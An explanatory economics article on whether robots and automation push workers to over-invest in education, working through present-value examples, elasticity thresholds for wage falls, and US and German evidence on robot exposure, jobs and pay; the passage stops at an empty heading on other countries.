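# Does automation push workers to over-invest in education? Theory, and the evidence on robots replacing labour

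## What does it mean to invest too much in education, and how do machines enter the choice?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. Some people respond to it by studying. A school leaver who sees pay falling at the local factory may go to college instead, and a worker who has lost a job there may retrain. Economists treat these decisions as investments in human capital, the skills and knowledge from schooling, training or experience that raise a person's earnings. People can invest too little or too much, and some economists argue that new technology leads them to invest too much.

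The argument that automation pushes workers to over-invest in education often mixes two claims. One is that machines replace workers, and so change what schooling is worth to them. The other is that technology which rewards skill draws people into a wasteful race for it. This race can happen without machines taking anyone's job. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, derives it from a model that contains no robots. Both claims start from the decision whether to study for another year.

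### Another year of study as an investment

Most of the cost of a year at college is the pay a student gives up, which is the opportunity cost of study. Becker (1975), in *Investment in Human Capital*, sets the cost of the investment equal to the earnings a person forgoes by making it, and treats tuition as a deduction from earnings. Mincer (1974), in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, splits the same total into time costs and direct money outlays. In return, the student hopes for the education wage premium, the extra pay that people with more schooling get compared with people with less.

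A person can earn 40,000 this year or spend the year studying. Studying costs 50,000, which is the lost salary plus 10,000 in fees. Afterwards the person earns 43,000 a year, a gain of 3,000 a year for 40 years. The gains add up to 120,000, but later gains are worth less today because money in hand can earn interest. At an interest rate of 4%, the first 3,000, a year away, is worth about 2,900 today, and the last, forty years away, is worth about 600. Together the forty gains are worth about 59,000 today, which is more than the 50,000 cost, so studying pays.

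The general rule is that a person studies if

g × [1 − (1 + i)^(−n)] ÷ i > w + f

where g is the yearly gain in pay, n the number of years it lasts, i the interest rate, w the pay given up and f the fees. Becker's preferred way to put the same thing is the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the gains are worth exactly what they cost. Here it is about 5.2%. That is less comfortable than it looks next to an interest rate of 4%, because Becker would have an informed investor demand something extra for risk and for the fact that nobody can sell an education or easily borrow against it.

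Because of discounting, pay given up now matters much more than pay lost at the end of a career. If study also shortened the working life by a year, the 40,000 lost in that final year would be worth only about 8,000 today. Mincer argues that, for schooling in general, the main cost is the postponement of earnings.

### What machines do to the demand for labour

Machines enter the calculation mainly through pay. Much of the evidence concerns industrial robots, which ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulators, programmable in three or more axes. An industrial robot is a jointed or sliding mechanism, often an arm, that can move in at least three independent ways and that engineers can reprogram for different jobs, typically welding, painting, assembly or packaging. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) excludes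 looms, elevators and cranes because they have a single purpose or need a human operator. The ISO standard classes robots that clean or carry things outside industry as service robots. Software alone does not qualify because it is not a manipulator.

Many studies of robots and jobs rely on statistics from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, which uses the ISO definition. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. They are spread very unevenly across countries. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, while South Korea has 1,066 (IFR, 2026).

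A machine is a substitute for a worker if cheaper or better machines reduce the demand for that worker's labour, and a complement if they increase it. The same robot can be a substitute for the welder and a complement to the technician who programs it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another.

Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a range of tasks. Robots can do the tasks up to some technical limit, people must do the rest, and progress in robotics moves the limit. Suppose a plant has 100 tasks with one worker on each, and robots take over 20 of them. The plant now needs only 80 workers to produce the same output. This fall in the demand for labour, caused by machines taking over people's tasks, is called the displacement effect. But the plant also produces more cheaply. If lower prices raise its sales by a quarter, the remaining 80 tasks need a quarter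 more labour, and employment returns to 100. The rise in the demand for labour caused by cheaper production is called the productivity effect. Some of this rise occurs in other businesses, because customers who pay less for the plant's product have more money to spend elsewhere.

Which effect is larger depends on the case. Brookings' *Will robots make job training (and workers) obsolete?* gives Henry Ford's assembly line as an example of a large productivity effect. The Model T became so cheap that demand rose for both the cars and the workers who built them. In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo add that labour also benefits when new tasks are created in which people have an advantage over machines.

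Even if total employment does not fall, the workers who lose jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. Di Giacomo and Lerch, who study robots and college enrolment in the United States, point out that less educated workers are more often in the manual, routine jobs that robots can do, and that displaced workers often lack the skills for the newly created jobs. This skills gap gives displaced workers, and school leavers who might have taken similar jobs, a reason to study.

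### The same decision after the machines arrive

Suppose machines cut the pay of people without the student's extra year of study from 40,000 to 36,000, while people who have it still earn 43,000. The year now costs the student 46,000 and adds 7,000 a year to pay, which is worth about 139,000 over 40 years. A decision that was fairly close is now easy. Graduates earn the same as before, so study has become more attractive only because the alternative pays less.

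That change affects the choice in two ways. It lowers the opportunity cost of study by 4,000, and it raises the wage premium by 4,000 a year, which is worth about 79,000 over a working life. So if the fall in pay is permanent, the premium ought to matter far more than the saving to a patient, well-informed student. If the fall lasts only for the year of study, the premium doesn't change and the only effect is the 4,000 saving. Job loss is the extreme case, because a worker who would otherwise be idle for the year pays only the fees, which a gain of about 500 a year would cover.

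The premium can also shrink. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that automation lowers the wage of whichever group it displaces, which may be the highly skilled. If machines took over enough of graduates' work to lower their pay from 43,000 to 42,000 while other pay stayed the same, the gain of 2,000 a year would be worth about 40,000, and the year of education would no longer be worth its cost.

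Becker warns that the premium should be measured as the absolute gap in pay, because that is what matters for the decision to study. Many statistics report the ratio instead. Suppose technology raises everyone's pay by 10% and replaces nobody. The ratio of 43,000 to 40,000 does not change, but the gap grows from 3,000 to 3,300. The larger gap is worth about 65,000, against a cost of 54,000 if fees do not change, so the net gain from study rises by about 2,000. Becker expected a stronger effect because he argued that the cost of investing would not rise at all. A rise in enrolment alongside new technology therefore does not show that machines have displaced anyone.

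The remaining channel is obsolescence. If a machine or a newer technique makes the skill in the original example worthless after 15 years, the gain of 3,000 a year is worth only about 33,000, well short of the 50,000 the skill cost. The skill has to last about 28 years for the investment to break even. More generally, Mincer states that people invest more in themselves when their skills depreciate slowly and when they expect a long working life.

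| Case | Cost of the year | Gain per year | Years it lasts | Value of the gain today | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 59,000 | +9,000 |
| Unschooled pay falls to 36,000 | 46,000 | 7,000 | 40 | 139,000 | +93,000 |
| Schooled pay falls to 42,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 40,000 | −10,000 |
| Skill obsolete after 15 years | 50,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 33,000 | −17,000 |
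| Unschooled pay falls and skill obsolete after 15 years | 46,000 | 7,000 | 15 | 78,000 | +32,000 |

The last row shows that the channels can have opposite effects. Study can be worthwhile even when the skill will not last, if the job available without it has become bad enough. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether automation leads people to study more or less.

In practice, skills rarely lose all their value at once. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Among advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation, about 29% asked in 2019 for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007. In computer and mathematical jobs, the figure was 47%. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that the initially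 high return to applied STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) degrees falls by more than half in the first decade of working life. A decline that large can change the decision. If the 3,000 in the example halved after ten years and then held steady, it would be worth about 42,000, and the year would lose money. However, these findings compare fields of study, and according to the 2020 paper, the long-run payoff to career-oriented degrees is still high, though smaller than early salaries suggest.

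Fear of obsolescence may change the kind of schooling workers choose rather than reduce the amount. Deming and Noray cite earlier theory in which workers take more general education as insurance in case skills tied to one technology become obsolete. A Brookings essay similarly argues that someone who expects a job to disappear has little reason to train narrowly for it and more reason to learn skills that are useful in other jobs, such as problem-solving and communication. The essay still defends job-specific training, because good programmes have large measured returns.

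### Private and social returns

Everything so far concerns the private return, which compares what the student gains with what the student pays. The social return counts the gains and costs to everybody. Over-investment means spending more time and money on education than would be best for society, because private gains exceed social gains.

An extra year of education can benefit the student and still be over-investment for society. Suppose the year wins a post that would otherwise have gone to a rival, and only 1,000 of the 3,000 gain is extra output. The other 2,000 is pay the rival would have received. The student still comes out 9,000 ahead, but society has spent 50,000 on extra output worth about 20,000. Kuhle's model depends on a gap of this type between what each person chooses and what a planner would choose for all. Subsidies can also create a gap, even when the whole gain is extra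 output. If the state pays a further 10,000 towards the teaching, the full cost is 60,000, slightly more than the 59,000 that the year produces, but the student bears only 50,000 of it.

Other forces make the social return higher than the private one. Education can benefit other people, which economists call a spillover. Colleagues may learn from a graduate, or an employer may be able to adopt a better process because someone on the staff understands it. Suppose the student gains only 2,000 a year, worth 40,000, and other people gain another 1,000 a year. The student will decline to study, and society will lose a year of schooling worth 59,000 that would have cost 50,000. Economists have also long attributed apparent under-investment in education to the difficulty of borrowing against future earnings, although Becker doubts that an eighteen-year-old would find it much easier to borrow for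 machinery.

So evidence that a degree pays its holder well or badly, or that robots raise enrolment, cannot by itself show over-investment. When robots push the pay of unschooled workers down to 36,000 because their labour now adds less to output, society also gives up less output while one of them studies. A planner would want more people at college for the same reason they want to go. Automation causes over-investment only if something else makes the pay gap larger than the gap in what people contribute.

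### Losing investments and overeducation

Education can also be a losing investment, meaning that it was a reasonable bet beforehand but cost the person more than it returned. Suppose the student knows in advance that the skill has a one in four chance of becoming obsolete after 15 years. The year of education is then worth about 53,000 on average, which is still more than it costs, and if pay reflects output, the bet is good for society too. But one student in four will lose about 17,000, despite having worked for years in a job that needed the training. Becker thought this kind of uncertainty was large. To explain why, he quoted the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that nearly a generation passes between the choice of a trade for a child and the full results, by which time the trade's character "may have been almost revolutionized".

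*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a different kind of loss, one that planners could have foreseen. In the model, an educational planner adopts AI because it teaches certain skills well, but overlooks that AI will also lower the pay for those skills.

Overeducation means having more schooling than one's job requires. Researchers who see education mainly as a signal to employers have studied it a good deal, because on that view people may acquire skills their jobs never use. But schooling beyond a job's requirements may still be worth having. For example, a graduate might manage a shop in a post that requires only a secondary-school certificate. If the extra year of schooling makes the graduate's work worth 3,000 more a year to the shop, and the owner pays the difference, the year has covered its cost for the graduate and for society. A survey that compares the manager's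 degree with the job's formal requirements would still count the manager as overeducated.

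## How close a substitute must a robot be before wages fall?

The extra year of study became a much better investment under the assumption that machines cut the pay of people without it from 40,000 to 36,000. But more robots can also raise pay. Whether pay falls or rises depends on how easily employers can replace people with robots, and on how much other investment follows the robots.

### The elasticity of substitution

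The elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is the percentage by which the ratio of robots to workers rises, for the same output, when robots become 1% cheaper relative to wages. At an elasticity of zero, the ratio does not change because the job needs robots and people in fixed proportions. At 1, the ratio rises by 1%, so the split of spending between robots and wages stays the same. Above 1, robots take a growing share of the spending as they get cheaper. At an infinite elasticity, robots and workers are perfect substitutes, and employers use whichever costs less.

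When the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour is above 1, adding robots reduces labour's share of income. Wages can still rise, because output is also growing and a smaller share of a larger output can be more money. Wages fall only at a higher elasticity.

### The wage condition

Let output Y depend on ordinary capital K, meaning buildings and conventional machinery, and on a mix X of human and robot labour:

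Y = K^a × X^(1−a)

Here a is the share of output that goes to the owners of ordinary capital, usually put at about one third. The mix combines human labour L and robot labour R with a constant elasticity of substitution σ:

X = [L^ρ + R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In a competitive market an employer pays a worker what the last unit of that labour adds to output. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the wage:

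w = (1−a) × K^a × X^(1/σ − a) × L^(−1/σ)

Adding robots while K and L stay fixed raises only X, which enters the wage equation with the exponent 1/σ − a. The wage therefore falls exactly when this exponent is negative, that is, when σ exceeds 1/a. If a is one third, the threshold for σ is 3.

The exponent combines two opposing effects. The −a term lowers pay because more labour, whether human or robot, has to share the same buildings and machines, so each further unit of the mix adds less to output. The 1/σ term raises pay because human labour has become scarce relative to robot labour, so each hour of it adds more to the mix. If robots are near-copies of people, the scarcity effect is small and pay falls. With perfect substitutes, adding robots that do the work of 37 people to a workforce of 100 cuts pay by 10%, which is the drop from 40,000 to 36,000.

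Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives the same condition for AI capital. Setting a to 0.33 gives a threshold of 3.03. The paper also splits the change in the wage into a productivity effect and a displacement effect. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% increase in AI capital raises output per hour by about 1.4%, displacement subtracts about 1.0%, and the wage rises by about 0.35%. Labour's share of income falls by the same 1.0%. At elasticities between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

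### When buildings and machinery catch up

Fixed capital is a reasonable assumption for a few years and a poor one for a working life. Robots make a warehouse more valuable, because more labour now uses it. In the model, the return on ordinary capital is a × (X/K)^(1−a), which goes up when X does. Investors respond by building more warehouses, and if they go on until the return is back at its old level, K has grown in the same proportion as X. Write K as k × X, with k constant, and the wage becomes

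w = (1−a) × k^a × (X/L)^(1/σ)

The crowding term has dropped out, so more robots now raise the wage at any finite elasticity and leave it unchanged if robots are perfect substitutes. All workers in this model are alike, so the result concerns the average wage. The table shows the effect of robots increasing the mix by 10% when a is one third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in wage, K fixed | Change in wage, K adjusted |
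|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.6% | +10.0% |
| 2 | +1.6% | +4.9% |
| 3 | 0 | +3.2% |
| 6 | −1.6% | +1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | −3.1% | 0 |

Much depends on the return on capital going back to its old level. In *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2016) describe a model in which it may not. When robots are almost perfect substitutes for people, investors at first move their money out of buildings and conventional machines and into robots. Traditional investment recovers later, but wages fall in absolute terms even as output keeps growing. The equation above allows for this, because if the return on capital stays above its old level, ordinary capital stays scarce relative to the mix, which means a smaller k and a lower wage.

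Berg and colleagues think it more realistic, at least for now, that robots are close but imperfect substitutes. In that case wages eventually recover, after about 20 years in their baseline. In a longer paper on the same subject, Berg, Buffie and Zanna warn that the eventual rise "can easily take generations". The first 20 years matter most to someone choosing whether to study, because at the 4% interest rate used earlier they make up about two thirds of the value today of a steady 40-year income. A student who is sure that wages will recover could therefore still be right to base the decision on wages in the short run.

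Automation can raise total wages in the long run and still leave particular groups of workers worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of low-skill and high-skill automation first holds the supply of capital fixed, then lets it adjust until its price returns to the long-run level. With capital fixed, automation raises the price of capital, which reduces the savings from using machines. Workers who lose tasks may also move into tasks that another group used to do and depress pay there, a ripple effect that can lower both groups' wages at once. Once capital has adjusted, both groups' wages can no longer fall together. Firms automate a task only if doing so cuts costs. If capital costs what it did before and competition removes excess profit, the saving must go to at least one group's wages, so total wages rise.

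Wages don't necessarily rise for workers whose tasks are automated. Displacement always falls hardest on the group it directly affects, so automating low-skill tasks widens the gap between high-skill and low-skill pay, while automating high-skill tasks narrows it.

In a calibrated model by Berg and colleagues, half of workers are close substitutes for robots, and the other, "skilled" half become more productive because of them. Over 50 simulated years, the real wage of the replaceable half falls by 40%, and its share of national income drops from 35% to 11%. The skilled half need not be the half with degrees. Its members may instead have the creativity or empathy that robots are least able to match.

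### DeCanio's threshold of 1.9

The threshold of 3 comes from a production function that economists chose partly for convenience. DeCanio (2016), in *Robots and humans*, asked how the spread of AI and robots would affect wages if the relationship between labour and output were based on data instead. DeCanio notes that with a conventional function of labour, robots and ordinary capital, more robots can raise or lower wages. The effect on wages therefore depends as much on the shape of the function as on the elasticity.

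DeCanio used a method, introduced by the economist Hendrik Houthakker in 1955, that models individual producers without adding up their capital. Each producer has a fixed capacity and a given output per worker, and operates only if that output at least covers the wage. For example, suppose five plants have room for 100 workers each, and their output per worker is 80,000, 60,000, 50,000, 38,000 and 30,000. At a wage of 40,000, the first three operate and employ 300 people. If robots that are perfect substitutes for workers then add the equivalent of 100 people, the fourth plant must open to employ the extra labour. It will open only if the wage is no more than 38,000, so the wage falls by 5%. If the fourth plant's output per worker were only 30,000, the wage would fall by 25%.

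How fast extra labour loses value thus depends on how productivity is spread among producers near the margin. Repeating the exercise at every possible wage gives the complete relationship between labour and output, and its shape depends on the distribution of productivity. Houthakker showed that a Pareto distribution, with a few very productive units and many less productive ones, gives the same power form as the equation in the previous derivation.

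A later paper on the same approach, *Simple efficiency‑distribution models of production, with an application to robotics* (2022), explains that the method needs the observed distribution of productivity and the share of output that goes to the inputs that are not fixed. It does not need a figure for the capital stock, so it avoids the problem at the centre of the Cambridge controversies. Economists there disputed whether lathes, lorries and office blocks can be added into one quantity called capital, given that their value depends on the rate of return the quantity is meant to explain. Franklin Fisher later showed that the production functions of separate firms can rarely be combined into a single function for the whole economy.

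DeCanio fitted several distributions to cross-sectional US productivity data. In the resulting relationships, the spread of robots and AI lowers aggregate wages, other things equal, if the elasticity of substitution between human and robot labour is greater than about 1.9. The threshold is lower for manufacturing.

In the earlier equation, a threshold of 1.9 means that each 1% added to the labour mix lowers the value of a further unit by about 0.53%, against 0.33% in the textbook case. Extra labour goes to less valuable uses sooner than the textbook function implies, so robots can lower wages without being such close substitutes for workers. The method takes the existing producers and their capacity as given, so the relevant comparison is the threshold of 3 in the fixed-capital case, and the 1.9 figure does not contradict the long-run result.

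DeCanio's figure of 1.9 is an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between robots and people above which wages fall. DeCanio left open whether the actual elasticity is above or below that threshold, and settling that takes separate evidence.

### Estimates of the actual elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity for capital in general are low. Wabenga Yango cites 0.4 to 0.6 from one survey, 0.5 to 0.7 from plant-level data, and about 1.3 from research that tries to explain labour's falling share of income. All are well below both thresholds, which is why Wabenga Yango calls an elasticity high enough to lower wages empirically implausible. But these estimates cover all kinds of capital, including lorries and buildings, and Wabenga Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

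Adachi (2023), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, estimated the elasticity for industrial robots directly from changes in their prices. Japan supplies about a third of the world's robots, and its robot association surveys producers every year on how many they sell, for how much, to which country and for what task. To get a robot price for each of 324 American occupations, Adachi matched the tasks to the occupations using relevance scores from a US government job-search tool. Between 1992 and 2007, the median price in the United States fell by 17%. It fell by 34% or more in a tenth of occupations and hardly changed in another tenth.

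A falling robot price could reflect weak demand from American factories instead of cheaper production in Japan. Adachi therefore left out American prices when measuring the change in cost, and removed whatever was common to all robots sold to a given country in a given year. Across all occupations, a 10% larger fall in robot costs went with wages about 1.2% lower. The same fall went with wages about 6% lower in production jobs such as welding and about 7% lower in transport and material-moving jobs, but had no clear effect in other groups.

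These correlations don't measure elasticities, because robots were improving and taking on new tasks while their prices fell. Adachi used a model of the world economy to separate these changes and obtained the following estimates.

| Occupations | Elasticity between robots and workers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All, assuming one common value | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Production | 2.95 | 0.42 |
| Transport and material moving | 2.90 | 0.48 |
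| Other routine work | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| Manual services | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| Abstract (professional, managerial, technical) | 0.64 | 1.24 |

Robots are evidently closer substitutes for people than capital in general, for which Adachi puts the upper end of earlier estimates at about 1.5. The common value of 2.05 is well below the textbook threshold of 3 and slightly above DeCanio's 1.9, but its standard error is 0.19, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1.9. For production workers, plausible values run from about 2.1 to 3.8. That whole range is above DeCanio's threshold for the whole economy and his lower one for manufacturing, and the textbook threshold is near its middle. For professional and managerial work, the jobs most graduates hope for, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out much. These figures come from a 2023 draft, and Adachi published a revised version as *Elasticity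 of substitution between robots and workers* (2025).

In *Robotic capital*, Battisti, Del Gatto and colleagues (2024) compared how robots affect workers with different levels of education. They combined robot counts and prices into a measure of robot capital for 17 industries in 35 countries from 1995 to 2009. They then estimated how output depended on robots, other capital, skilled labour and unskilled labour, without assuming a particular production function. The median elasticity was 0.163 between robots and unskilled workers and 0.000 between robots and skilled workers. In OECD countries, the corresponding figures were 0.222 and −0.001.

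These values are far from both thresholds, but they cannot be compared with them directly. They are Morishima elasticities, which extend the idea of substitution to several inputs at a given level of output and can be negative when two inputs are complements. The elasticity in the wage condition, σ, cannot be negative and is a single constant for the whole mix. A Morishima value of 0.163 in an industry where robots are a few per cent of capital therefore does not show that σ is 0.163 or that wages will not fall. Battisti and colleagues care mainly about which of their two elasticities is larger.

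The data are more informative on that comparison. The elasticity for unskilled workers was the larger of the two in 50% of cases in the late 1990s, 60% in the early 2000s and 72% from 2005 to 2009. But in transport equipment, one of the industries with the most robots, the medians are the other way round. Fewer than half of the individual estimates are statistically significant, and the robot prices for most countries are averages from other countries on the same continent. Battisti and colleagues also warn that industries may choose robots and workers in response to productivity changes not recorded in the data, which would bias the estimates.

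An earlier version of the work, *Robots versus Labor Skills* (2021), divided workers into three skill groups and found that the middle group was the most vulnerable to robots. This matters more to a school leaver than the average effect across all workers. If robots can replace middle-skilled workers most easily, a little more training may prepare a school leaver for jobs that robots can do, and only a longer course would lead to less vulnerable jobs.

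### Why one elasticity can mislead

The thresholds of 3 and 1.9 apply to a single wage for all workers. The wage in one occupation, such as welding, can fall at a much lower elasticity. In Adachi's model, robots and welders together produce welding, which the economy combines with the output of every other occupation. The elasticity between occupations is about 0.7 to 0.8, so customers want only a little more welding when it gets cheaper, and its value drops quickly as robots supply more of it. Repeating the earlier derivation for one small occupation shows that, if welders stay in welding, more robots lower their wage whenever the elasticity between robots and welders exceeds the elasticity between occupations. The threshold is then below 1, and an estimate of 2.95 is far above it. With these values, robots that increase the supply of welding by 10% would cut welders' pay by about 9%.

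In practice, some welders would move to other work, which would soften the fall in their wages and spread it to other occupations. The principle still holds for groups defined by schooling. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) uses separate elasticities of substitution between robots and low-skill workers, between AI and high-skill workers, and between the two kinds of work. AI affects high-skill wages more strongly than low-skill wages as long as it can replace high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers can. An economy-wide average of such elasticities could be well below 1.9 even if the pay gap that students respond to changed a great deal.

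Elasticity has a more basic limitation when machines take over whole tasks, because it describes how employers respond to prices with a given technology. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation changes the technology itself by increasing the range of tasks machines can do. In the earlier example, a plant has robots on 20 of its 100 tasks and people on the other 80. If every product needs all 100 tasks in fixed proportions and people cost more than robots wherever robots can do the work, a further fall in the price of robots leaves the ratio at 20 to 80, and an economist would measure an elasticity of zero. If engineers then teach the robots 20 more tasks, the plant needs only 60 workers for the same output, even though the measured elasticity was as far below the threshold as it could be.

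This is close to how economists model actual robots. Adachi shows that his production structure reduces to the one in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American robots and jobs as the elasticity within each occupation approaches zero.

Adachi's estimates suggest that in the United States, growth in the range of tasks robots could do mattered more than the fall in their price. Robots took over the most tasks in occupations in the middle of the wage distribution, whereas the fall in robot prices had no systematic relation to an occupation's pay. Together the two changes account for about 6% of the rise in the ratio of high to middle wages between 1990 and 2007. They also raised the country's real income by about 0.2 percentage points, most of which went to producers as profit. Counts of newly installed robots, which some studies link to regional job losses, do not separate the two changes.

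## What happened to jobs and pay where industrial robots arrived?

Economists have studied how robots affected jobs and pay by comparing places that received many robots with places that received far fewer. These comparisons show how large the losses were relative to the 10% pay cut in the earlier example, and which workers bore them.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Nobody publishes a count of robots for each American town. The IFR counts them by country and industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predict how many robots reached each area from the industries it had earlier. They call this prediction exposure to robots. Their areas are 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. For each zone,

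exposure = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local employment × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose car makers add 60 robots per 1,000 workers over some period, plastics makers add 10, and other industries add none. In one town, 10% of workers make cars and 10% make plastics, so its exposure to robots is 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 robots per 1,000 workers. A second town has the same plastics industry but makes clothes instead of cars, so its exposure is 1. The share of people with a job falls by 3.4 percentage points in the car town and by 1 point in the clothing town. The car town's exposure is higher by 6 robots per 1,000 workers and its fall in employment is larger by 2.4 points, a difference of 0.4 points for each extra robot per 1,000 workers.

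The full study does this with all 722 zones and allows for differences in population and industry. It uses each zone's industry mix from 1970, before modern robots, so that changes caused by robots cannot affect the prediction. It also subtracts the robots an industry would have added just by growing, although this makes little difference because there were few robots in 1993.

Something else may also cause both job losses and robot purchases. If a union pushes up wages at American car plants, the plants might cut staff and buy robots at the same time, and all the lost jobs would wrongly count as an effect of the robots in the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measure how fast each industry adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Better welding robots should lead car makers in both Sweden and Michigan to buy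 them, but a wage dispute in Michigan should not affect purchases in Sweden.

In zones where the European measure of exposure was higher by one robot per 1,000 workers, the American measure was higher by about 1.15, and the employment rate fell by about 0.45 percentage points more. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives a loss of 0.39 percentage points for each additional American robot per 1,000 workers. Economists call the European figures an instrument because they use them only to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology.

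The method assumes that an industry has the same number of robots per worker everywhere in the country. A car plant in Ohio with no robots would count the same as a fully automated one in Michigan. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this assumption indirectly and found that commuting zones with higher predicted exposure had more robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots. The instrument also fails if something else, such as cheap imports, hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States.

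### The United States

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over roughly the same period, so these figures approximate the effect on an average zone.

A 0.77% cut to a salary of 40,000 is about 310 a year. If the cut were permanent and affected only people without the extra year of study, it would raise the present value of that year by about 6,100. The 10% cut in the earlier example is far larger than the effect of robots on wages in the average American area. It is closer to the estimated effect in Detroit, which had about nine more robots per 1,000 workers than West Palm Beach, Florida, an area near the bottom of the range. At the estimated rate, that difference corresponds to wages about 8% lower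 in Detroit than in West Palm Beach.

The employment estimate amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, though Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people. The other losses come from lower local spending. Welders who lose their jobs spend less in shops and put off house repairs, so other people lose work too. Manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 of the 0.45 points in the employment estimate before the division by 1.15. Other industries that lost jobs included construction, retail and personal services.

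The national effect is smaller. The employment rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fall by 0.42%. People all over the country can buy the cheaper goods that robots help to make, and the profits go to owners who may live far from the factory. A comparison between zones cannot measure gains that all zones share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate them with a model of trade between zones, using assumptions such as robots cutting costs by about 30%. They advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones. By the national estimate, robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs by 2007. Adding up the local effects would give about 756,000.

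The choice to study depends on which workers lost jobs and pay. Employment fell most among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. But jobs and wages also fell for people with some college education and for those with a college or professional degree, and people with a master's or doctorate did not gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this last result surprising and suggest that robots, unlike computers, may not directly make highly educated workers more productive.

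A degree still gave some protection. Wages fell clearly for workers without one at every level up to the 85th percentile, while only the lowest-paid 15% of graduates had clear losses. This suggests that the premium for a degree grew in exposed areas, mainly because pay fell for workers without degrees.

It also matters whether the losses last, since a temporary fall in pay mostly just reduces the wages a student gives up during a year of study. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment loss shrank from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, but the wage loss grew from 0.77% to 1.1%. They suggest that some jobs came back as wages adjusted downwards. If so, a school leaver in an exposed area would have been right to treat the lower pay as more than temporary.

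About three quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work. In principle, they could have studied without giving up much pay. But claims for retirement and disability benefits also rose in exposed zones, and many of the claimants were probably unlikely to enrol at college.

### Germany

Germany has many more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as the instrument. They found no clear effect on total employment. Each additional robot in a county was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in other sectors.

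For the United States, a rough split of the six lost jobs, using manufacturing's share of the employment estimate, gives the following comparison.

| Jobs per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about −2 | −1.7 |
| Rest of the local economy | about −4 | +2.0 |
| Total | about −6 | +0.3 |

The two studies count jobs somewhat differently, so small differences in the table mean little. The large difference is in jobs outside manufacturing. Almost all the German gains were in business services, which sell to other firms and include IT, cleaning and security. Some of these jobs may not be new. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners move from manufacturing to services in the statistics while doing the same work. Dauth and colleagues think automation may speed up this kind of outsourcing.

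The German figures are also less certain than they look. Counties with similar industries tend to experience similar economic shocks, so 402 counties provide less information than 402 unrelated cases would. When Dauth and colleagues allow for this, neither the manufacturing loss nor the service gain is statistically significant at the 5% level, although both are under conventional calculations. The estimated effect on total employment changes when they control for trade and investment in computers, but it stays small and statistically insignificant.

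The study also traced who bore the losses, using German social security records that follow individuals from job to job. Workers already in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at their original plant if they lived in a county exposed to robots. About three quarters of the additional workers who stayed had moved to a different occupation at the same plant. On average, the new occupations paid better and involved less routine work.

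A separate comparison covered about 720,000 manufacturing workers over 20 years. Workers in an industry with many new robots (at the 75th percentile) spent 171 more days at their original employer than workers in one with few (at the 25th). Their total earnings were lower by about 9% of one year's pay, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, people who stayed at their plant gained, while those who left lost. Machine operators in the industry with more robots lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years.

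More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never got a factory job. Employers kept the workers they had and hired fewer new ones. Most of these young people started out in services instead, where the number of entrants rose by more than it fell in manufacturing. A count of layoffs would miss this effect because these young people never had factory jobs to lose.

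For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under who had a university degree rose by about 0.11 percentage points, and the share who had an apprenticeship qualification fell by about 0.09 points. The average county gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, which would mean a rise of about 0.5 points in the first share and a fall of about 0.4 points in the second. Both results remain statistically significant with the more cautious calculation.

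Dauth and colleagues conclude that young people responded to automation by choosing university over vocational training. The data are consistent with that, but they cover people who work in a county, not people who grew up there. Exposed counties also drew service workers from elsewhere, who may account for some of the additional graduates. German apprentices study as well as work, so the change was largely from one kind of education to another. It does not show how much the total time and money spent on education rose, or whether the increase was excessive. Older workers do not seem to have gone back to university, and any retraining they did took place inside the plant.

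### Results from other countries

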